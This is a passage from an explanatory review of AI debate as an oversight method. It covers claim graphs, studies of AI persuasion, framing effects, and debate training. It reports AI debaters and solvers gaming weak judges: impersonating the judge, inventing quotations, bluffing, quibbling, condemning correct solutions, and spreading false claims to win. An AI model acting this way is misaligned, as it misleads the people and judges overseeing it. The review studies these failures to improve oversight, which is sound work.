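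Developers can reduce the effect of wording by training the scorer to give paraphrases the same score. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a scoring model on claims already labeled true, false or uncertain. The formula computes each claim's strength, and training adjusts the base scores to bring that strength closer to the label. An optional penalty equals the variance of the model's scores for several paraphrases of one argument. If two versions of Bob's reason scored 0.5 and 0.7, the penalty would be 0.01, and it would be 0 if the scores were equal.

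This addresses the problem directly, but the penalty covers only the paraphrases in the training set, and a debater will look for wording that the set left out. The rest of the training also needs claims with known answers, while AI debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't supply. Freedman and colleagues' argument writer also differs from a debater, because it writes both sides and is rewarded when the verdict is correct.

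Another option is to base the scores on evidence. In a debate about a hidden story, a node's score could depend on whether a verified quotation supports it. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives an example with news reports about whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline said it had, but the article said violent vomiting had caused the tear. A scoring model rated the article's text at 0.62 for credibility and the headline at 0.40, so in the graph the text attacked the headline. With this information, a language model correctly answered that the pepper had not burned the hole. The same model had answered wrongly when it read only the passages.

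The melting-ice argument fails at the step from the statements to the conclusion, so evidence for each node would not fix it. To account for weak steps, Han and colleagues score each link separately and multiply a node's strength by the score of its link. If the links from the three ice statements each scored 0.3, each statement would contribute 0.27 instead of 0.9, and a reply that kept its strength of 0.95 would win. But to see that the step is weak, whoever scores the links would need some of the physics knowledge that the judge lacks.

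### Sounding persuasive and winning under formal rules

One reason to use formal rules is that the debater who sounds best may not argue best. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a platform called PERSUASIO, which records each speaker's commitments rather than scoring a graph. It allows certain moves, such as making a claim, asking for a reason, conceding or retracting. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own, and a debate that goes on too long is a draw.

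The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare in the United Kingdom. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine language-model systems, which were built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium with more or fewer added components. Separately, 3,234 people compared excerpts from the transcripts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

The nine model systems took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two systems people found most persuasive, which could both look up material for their arguments, fell to 13th and 14th, while the student people found least persuasive came 10th.

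So in this sample, seeming persuasive was not the same as winning under these rules. The study has no significance tests and covers only one topic. It also can't show which debaters were right, because the questions have no agreed answers.

The formal ranking may not measure the quality of reasoning either. Each language model decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. A debater that never does either can't lose, but one that honestly withdraws a mistaken opening claim loses at once. Penalizing honest retraction would be a serious flaw in a rule for AI debate. Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that models that tend to defer to others could rank low for that reason alone.

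*GRASP* also separates structure from persuasion. It used its formula to predict which side voters had found more convincing in 5,717 online debates, and the formula was right about half the time, as a coin toss would be. Being unrelated to persuasion would be encouraging if the formula were good at finding the truth, but *GRASP* says explicitly that its scores do not measure truth.

### Formula verdicts compared with direct reasoning

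A formula is worth using only if it judges debates at least about as well as a model that simply reads them. Han and colleagues compared the two on 2,186 questions from six collections of debates, including online arguments, public debates, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. One of the methods they tested is their own, which builds its graph from the actual speakers' viewpoints.

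| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| Language model reading the debate | 74.4% |
| Han and colleagues' graph, neutral root | 74.8% |
| Decision model reading the debate | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' graph, root scored by the decision model | 78.4% |

ArgLLM did about 9 points worse than direct reading, perhaps partly because it makes up its own arguments about the outcome instead of building its graph from what the speakers said. With a neutral root, the graph built around the speakers did about as well as direct reading. Its lead over the decision model, a system that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text, was only 1.4 points. In the best version, the decision model supplied the root's score.

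Most of these questions ask who won or who persuaded whom. For example, the correct answer for one public debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sports is that the side in favor gained more audience support. If style helps speakers win, a method that ignores style should do worse on such questions even if it is better at finding the truth. ArgLLM's poor result is therefore weak evidence against using formulas to find true answers.

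Han and colleagues gave a language model the same two-layer graph that their formula used, including all the scores, and asked it to decide. The model was right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for the formula.

Their tests on factual claims are more relevant to truth. A method called ArgRAG turns retrieved passages into a graph and computes whether they support a claim. With ten passages per claim, it was less accurate than a language model that read the same passages:

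| Dataset | Model reading the passages | Graph, equal base scores | Graph, model-assigned base scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 78.2% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 78.0% | 62.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 83.0% | 79.5% | 80.5% |

On all three datasets, model-assigned scores worked slightly better than treating every passage as equally strong, despite any distortion in the scores.

MArgE's accuracy depends heavily on the language model's own estimate of whether the claim is true. When every claim started with a neutral score of 0.5, MArgE at its best settings was right on 71.5, 69.5 and 58.0 percent of claims in three datasets. GPT-4o-mini, the model that scored the arguments, was right on 80.2, 79.4 and 76.0 percent when asked directly. Letting it score the claim as well raised MArgE's accuracy by about 13 points on average, enough to beat the direct answers on two of the datasets.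 In AI debate, the judge usually doesn't have such a reliable initial estimate.

With the claim scored this way, MArgE also did better than free-text debate judged by the same model in seven of nine comparisons. With Llama and Phi as the debaters, debate accuracy on one dataset ranged from 59 to 84 percent, depending on which model defended the right answer and which spoke first. MArgE avoids this problem because each model writes arguments both for and against the claim. For the same reason, its results don't show how well a graph would work against a debater trying only to win.

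In some systems, the formula informs the model's decision instead of replacing it. In the pepper example, Han and colleagues gave the model the credibility scores and a list of the passages that survived the attacks in the graph. With ten passages per claim, this raised accuracy on CONFACT from 78.2 to 80.3 percent but lowered it slightly on the other two datasets. The model also read every passage in full, so persuasive wording could influence it again.

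## Persuasion carried by the claims themselves

A claim graph keeps a speaker's claims, so it also keeps any persuasion that comes from the claims rather than the delivery. Recent experiments with AI chatbots suggest that claims account for more of the persuasion than delivery does. Each participant talked with a persuader that had no opponent, so the experiments are closer to consultancy than to debate. Most also measured changes of opinion on political questions that have no agreed answer.

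### Facts as a tool of persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the statement with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

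The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present facts and evidence. Compared with the control group, the model moved opinion by 8.3 points with the basic instructions and by 10.6 points with the instructions to use facts, the most of the eight. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instructions, and so did "deep canvassing," in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

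Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in every conversation, 466,769 in all. Its counts agreed well with professional fact-checkers' counts. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.76, though the confidence interval is very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim went with another 0.30 points of opinion change (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

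The experiments randomly assigned the instructions, so they show that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. They don't show that the number of facts is the reason, because that number wasn't randomly assigned and the same instructions may also have made the arguments more relevant or better organized.

A later study, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), tested the value of facts more directly by forbidding an AI to use them. US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. The standard AI lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. An AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8 points, although it told more stories and made more appeals to empathy. Some of that 3.8-point drop may not be persuasion, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a second experiment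 after a chat about an unrelated subject. Assignment was again random, so evidence and reasoning together caused most of the effect. Telling participants that the exchange was a debate made no detectable difference.

### Accuracy falls when models optimize for persuasion

One part of the 2025 experiments resembles the training of a debater. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With two open Llama models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added 1.15 claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The selected replies probably also differed in ways that the claim count doesn't measure.

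Accuracy fell much further when the most persuasive models had instructions to use facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under these instructions and fewer than 10 under the others. Perhaps a model that has to produce so many facts runs out of ones it can recall reliably.

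The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More persuasive models are also not always less accurate. Among models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

A reward for winning might push a debater to make more claims, some of them false. Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. The AI made about 22 claims in each, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The averages were about 6 claims and 16 percent. A debate opponent would have had six or seven inaccurate claims to answer in each of the 500 conversations, on average.

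### What happened when researchers limited the AI's output

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, again on British policy questions. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

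In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of these coached debaters, an ordinary AI, or an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters had.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with ordinary AI |
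|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | – |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4 to 5 | −4.1 points |

The ordinary AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The difference between the limited AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write and how fast. It is weaker evidence about the role of claims, because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. Participants' ratings suggest that information was the cause. With the limit in place, their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

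The rest of the evidence that claims drive persuasion is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. They conclude that claim density could account for much of the AI's advantage.

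This explanation poorly fits one comparison in the table, in which the limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. (The debaters' figure is calculated from the researchers' report that coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54 percent.) A claim from a skilled human may be more persuasive than one from an AI, or the debaters may have made up for having fewer claims in some other way.

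The limit also made the AI's writing denser. Judging from the averages, the ordinary AI made about one claim every 50 words and the limited AI about one every 30. Capping the length of speeches in AI debates will probably have the same effect.

### Listing every claim, or only a few

If a graph lists every claim, an AI that makes 37 claims gets 37 nodes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person responds to, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A complete graph would not change the first two effects. It might strengthen the third, because a judge can see at a glance which side has more nodes, and a formula such as DF-QuAD also rewards extra nodes.

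A cap on the number of nodes should weaken all three. The result for the limited AI suggests it would, but Costello and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for doubt. In one version, they told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard AI.

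The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so the short version may not really have been better. But the estimated difference ranges from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. At the British rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have made the short version about 2.6 points worse, which is outside that range. The comparison is rough, since a conspiracy theory is a different kind of belief from a view on tax policy. Still, it suggests that an AI can drop a third of its claims without becoming much less persuasive, perhaps because it drops the weakest ones first. A cap may have to remove much more than a third of a debater's claims to make it less persuasive.

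Even a cap that left persuasion unchanged could help the opponent by limiting how many false claims they have to rebut. A debater with three nodes can make at most three if each node contains only one claim. Those rebuttals matter because people are poor at spotting false claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). However, as in feature debate, the limit may leave an honest debater too little space to make their case.

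### Two descriptions of the same outcome

A cap on nodes doesn't limit what a debater can do with the wording of each one. The classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked university students to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about the lives each program would save and another about the deaths it would allow:

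| Wording | Certain option | Risky option | Chose certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so both groups had the same choice. The change in wording moved 50 percent of the students from one option to the other.

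The claim "200 people will be saved" is short and contains no jargon, repetition or display of confidence, so a faithful extractor would copy it into a node unchanged. It would do the same with "400 people will die." The first claim doesn't mention the other 400 people, and some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will live. A node could avoid both problems by giving both numbers: "200 of the 600 people will live and 400 will die."

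Tversky and Kahneman's students were choosing which risk to take, and neither choice was wrong, so the 50-point shift does not predict what would happen in AI debate. Evidence on questions with correct answers comes from tests of language models. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, reports that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question mentions a different possible answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found a similar problem in simple numerical comparisons, where the wording of the question pushed models toward errors in a particular direction.

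Models also choose slanted wording without being told to. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models six true facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three in favor and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The researchers tested 12 model versions in 160 scenarios.

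Having a goal hardly changed which facts the models included, and they still mentioned 98.9 percent of the favorable facts and 98.5 percent of the unfavorable ones. But 11 of the 12 models put favorable facts significantly earlier, and all 12 described the facts in more favorable terms. For example, calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small. On a scale from −1 (wording that hurts the goal) to 1 (wording that helps it), the average wording score rose by 0.20.

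A claim graph would change the order again, but it could easily keep the word "just." The graph would still pass a check that every fact in the speech has a node. Omission is likely to be more common in debate than in these summaries, because Giannouris and colleagues' models had room for all six facts, while a debater who has only a few nodes and is rewarded for winning has a strong incentive to leave out the unfavorable ones.

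### Rhetoric and emotion in short arguments

Many rhetorical devices matter less than their reputation suggests. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) wrote 336 short arguments for and against 12 British policies. Each argument used one of 14 rhetorical elements, such as a metaphor, a moral appeal or a comparison with another country. They showed pairs of arguments to 3,317 people and asked which was more persuasive.

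Appeals to authority came out strongest on average, while metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives came out weakest. But the averages were close, and Blumenau and Lauderdale put the probability that appeals to authority are the strongest of the 14 types at only 53 percent. The persuasiveness of arguments of the same type varied much more from one issue to another. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalizing the railways and among the least persuasive for expanding surveillance powers. Longer arguments did somewhat better than shorter ones, and there was only weak evidence that emotional language helped.

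In these results, metaphors were among the least persuasive elements and expert endorsements were among the most. An extractor building a claim graph would remove most metaphors but keep a statement that an expert body supports a policy.

People often misjudge what persuades them, so Blumenau and Lauderdale checked the ratings with 6,600 new respondents. Each read a paragraph in favor of a policy and a paragraph against it. One paragraph combined the arguments that had done best for its side in the first experiment, and the other combined those that had done worst. On all 12 issues, support was higher when the strong arguments favored the policy. The largest difference was 19 percentage points, for a tax on sugar. The strong and weak paragraphs differed in content as well as in wording, so these differences mainly measure what a speaker gains by picking the right arguments, a choice that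 a claim graph leaves to the debater.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 250 pairs of English and German arguments to be more or less emotional while keeping the meaning. Readers then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. The verdict stayed the same in 54 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the source of the arguments.

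Some of the other verdicts would have changed anyway, because people are inconsistent, so it is more informative to compare how often emotion helped with how often it hurt. In arguments from parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debate site, it helped and hurt equally often. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health and law, it hurt in 30 percent of cases and helped in 14 percent. An extractor that removed emotional wording would therefore have a small effect on average and would sometimes help the speaker. Eleven language models showed similar overall rates to people but predicted people's verdicts on individual pairs poorly.

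Appeals to authority work on model judges too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models preferred responses labeled as written by a human to those labeled as written by a language model, and the label "Expert" strengthened the preference. Newer judges do not seem less prone to such biases. In the twelve bias tests of *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 more than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o.

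### What a single node can still carry

The vacation debate can illustrate six kinds of persuasion that survive in a node. The wordings and figures are invented. Each row gives a persuasive node, a plainer version, and a node that an opponent could add in reply:

| Kind | Persuasive node | Plainer node | Attacking node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded term | Bali's beaches are choked with tourists. | Bali's beaches have many visitors. | No good one |
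| Jargon | Bali offers superior ambient thermal conditions. | Bali is warmer. | No good one |
| Choice of comparison | Stomach illness is twice as common among visitors to Bali. | 2 in 100 visitors to Bali get a stomach illness, compared with 1 in 100 in Alaska. | The difference is only 1 visitor in 100. |
| Implied causation | Flight delays doubled after a new airline took over the route. | Flight delays doubled in the year a new airline took over the route. The cause is unknown. | The airport closed a runway that year. |
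| Appeal to authority | A leading travel expert recommends Bali. | One travel writer recommends Bali but gives no reason. | The expert gives no reason. |
| Omission | Bali is warm in January. | Bali is warm in January, which is in its rainy season. | January is in Bali's rainy season. |

None of the experiments above let an opponent reply, so we can only infer how well these attacks would work. They should work best against omissions and misleading comparisons, because the opponent only has to supply the missing fact. Implied causation is harder to expose, because the opponent has to know of another possible cause, or at least persuade the judge that one event following another does little to show that the first caused the second.

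In most of these cases the original node is true, so the opponent's new node should attack the answer or, if the graph allows it, the link from the original node to the answer. Bali is warm in January whether or not it rains, but the rain is a reason against going there. If the extractor records the rain as an attack on the claim about warmth, a scoring formula will lower the strength of a true claim.

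An attack on an appeal to authority helps only if the judge can tell a good source from a bad one. If Bob cites a leading expert and Alice answers with another, the judge may just compare the experts' credentials. Asking for the expert's reasons is more useful, because they can become nodes that Alice can attack.

Loaded terms and jargon are the hardest to answer with a node, since they may add nothing false. Bob could reply that "choked" is an exaggeration, but he would use up a node arguing about one word and remind the judge of it. If the word implies something checkable, he can dispute that instead, for example by noting that most of the beaches are half empty. Otherwise the wording has to be fixed before the judge sees the graph. A neutral extractor could reword the node, or the rules could let Bob propose a plainer version and require Alice to accept it or explain what it leaves out.

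## Whether more persuasive debaters help judges

A debater can win by sounding impressive, by finding a decisive fact, or by making a hard point easy to follow. The main objection to removing persuasive style from AI debate is that doing so may also remove the last two skills. In some studies, judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning.

Such a result could have three explanations. More persuasive debaters may choose better evidence, explain more clearly why it matters, or just have a stronger style, which would help the judge only if style came more easily to the side that is right. In the debate about the melting ice, an honest debater could quote a measurement of the water level, explain how the melted ice fills the space below the surface, or sound surer than its opponent. A claim graph would keep the measurement, part of the explanation and almost none of the confident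 tone.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy in hidden-story debates

The best-known evidence comes from Khan and colleagues. They asked questions about a story the judge couldn't see, each with two possible answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. They used best-of-N sampling to make a debater more persuasive without training it. The model writes N versions of its argument, and a second model, which can't see the story either, picks the one most likely to convince the judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to a model's criticism. Neither method uses the right answers, so both select only for persuasiveness.

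The researchers built 20 debaters from four language models and matched them in a tournament. They turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win at this rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about 76 percent of debates. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending right answers and wrong ones. When two copies of the same debater face each other, the formula gives the judge's accuracy:

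accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating when wrong − rating when right) / 400))

Judges become more accurate only if a debater improves more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods. If optimization raised both ratings by 300 points, the debater would easily beat its old self, but the judge would be no more accurate.

Khan and colleagues found exactly that. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive ones. On a separate set of questions, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher overall ratings. With strong debaters, who picked the best of 16 arguments, the results were:

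| Procedure | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the model judge less accurate, although the same methods for increasing persuasiveness had helped it in debate, where an opponent was present. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbot training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so optimization mostly improved their defense of wrong ones.

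The table's results for human judges come from debaters at only one level of persuasiveness, so the evidence linking persuasiveness to accuracy comes from model judges.

### Quotations and length limits

These debates already had some of the structure a claim graph would impose. Each debater had at most 150 words per turn, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that software had verified.

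The word limit kept Khan and colleagues from mistaking longer arguments for better ones. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments earned higher ratings. Their early attempts to improve the debaters had also made the speeches longer, so they couldn't tell whether the arguments had become better or just wordier.

The quotations probably explain more of the gain. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side defending the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their main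 experiments because they make the format more natural for human readers.

This test favors better evidence over the other two explanations. A debater limited to quotations can't explain anything or adopt a confident tone, yet the judge did better. The debaters still used persuasive skill, since they chose their quotations to win. A graph whose nodes were verified quotations would let debaters use that skill while removing the prose that helped the wrong side.

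The result may not extend far beyond questions about stories, and Khan and colleagues tested it only with a model judge. A person might need someone to explain a few lines from an unfamiliar story. But the human judges' mistakes also suggest that evidence matters. They most often erred because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing its quotations badly.

### What training to win teaches a debater

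Training can teach a model new arguments, including new tricks, whereas best-of-N sampling can only select from arguments the model already writes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. During the final round of training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

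The researchers trained a consultant in much the same way. It became more convincing, and the judge agreed with it about 50 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than it had before. The consultant used 70 percent fewer quotations, although that change was barely significant, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it had never trained against. Across versions of the debater, win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultant was only 0.51, so it seems to have learned what worked on the judge it trained against.

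Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out how much of debate's advantage comes from the debaters' replies to each other. They compared four procedures:

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, in separate sessions whose results the researchers average | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, from consultants who can't see each other's arguments | 75% |
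| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate appear before either side replies to the other. The other two may come from the replies or from the difference in training. Judges were as accurate with one-round debates, which have no replies, as with two-round debates. The judge mostly benefited from comparing the two sides' evidence, which a claim graph would make easy. The graph's attack links might have added little, at least with these debaters, though a stronger model might write rebuttals that a judge could use.

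Arnesen and colleagues also criticize the consultancy baseline in Khan and colleagues' study. The judge in that study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, so some of debate's lead over consultancy came from the judge's tendency to agree. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their own judge on human verdicts to reduce this problem, and debate still did better than consultancy.

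They also point out that debaters can't make the judge more accurate by learning a stylistic trick, such as repetition, that works equally well for true and false claims. So style can explain the gains in accuracy only if it helps the truthful side more.

### Whether sincere arguments sound better

Style would favor the truth if models argued less fluently for things they didn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other disputed questions, and kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it.

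All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. So the arguments that looked better tended to lose. If the same is true of factual questions, a judge who treats polish as a sign of truth will often be wrong, and removing polish would do little harm.

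Sincerity may have contributed little to the winning advantage. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 84 percent of the time, whoever argued for it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own views influenced its verdicts. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater defending its own position would usually be defending the judge's too. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincere arguments lead judges to the truth.

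It also shows that a model's choice of side does not reliably indicate what it believes. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the model, the model often chose to argue for the judge's presumed view.

### Debates in which the judge can see everything

Hiding the story from the judge favors the view that persuasive debaters help by supplying evidence, because the judge has not read the story. Arnesen and colleagues point out that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found a similar link between persuasiveness and accuracy on reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce it on other kinds of tasks. Mathematics is a better test of whether debaters help by explaining, since the judge can read the whole problem and still miss an error.

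Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied debate training on such problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which resembles RLHF but has a model in place of human raters. RLAIF's main weakness is reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

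In their version of debate, a solver writes a solution to a competition-style problem and a critic then argues against it. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both roles, while the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never changed. The judge gave eight votes on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called its answer correct, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward:

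| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the solver |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between an ordinary judge and a perfect one. The 2-point difference is small, and the reported statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

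The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising. With one, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On questions with no known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful than one would judge from the 2 points alone.

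Without a critic, the solver learned crude ways to persuade the judge, such as using authoritative language and inserting comments impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, the impersonation appeared about 90 percent of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver did not develop these habits when there was a critic. The critic did best by pointing out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. A claim graph could record those objections as attacks on particular links.

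### What the critic did with its words

In early debate training runs with no word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for exceeding the limit.

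The word limits stopped the critic from winning by length, but at 150 words it turned to bold text and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. It also quibbled about the wording of problems. Instructing the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favored attacking every solution.

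Kenton and colleagues warn that word limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. Claim graphs face a similar objection because they also force debaters to be brief. However, the solver's accuracy reached similar peaks in runs with different word limits. Competition mathematics may be unusually well suited to short critiques, because a critic can often refute a solution by identifying one bad step. An objection to a research plan or a medical recommendation may need more space.

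A weaker judge made the critic more dishonest. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic resorted to what they call "audacious bluffs." It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters. When the researchers then let the solver rebut the critic, the solver also used capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

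Verdicts improved here while both sides' style got worse. The most likely reason is that the solver could now answer false accusations. A claim graph would remove the capitals but keep the rebuttal, and software could reject the invented quotations.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The critics condemned both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh, emotional terms, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, a critic would agree with a solution, then denounce it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A claim graph would expose that tactic because the critic's agreement and its attack would both appear as nodes.

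Even so, the solvers in that experiment became more accurate, possibly because a critic that condemns every solution equally lowers all the scores without changing which solution scores best. Rising accuracy in a trained solver therefore doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts are sound, and a developer who wants to rely on those verdicts has to measure them separately.

### Does the critic need to be persuasive?

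These training runs improve the solver and the critic together, so they can't show whether a more persuasive critic helps the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two in 2026 with best-of-N sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and weaker models judged them. The researchers could then select solutions, criticisms or both by how well they persuaded the judge, and check how often the selected solution was correct.

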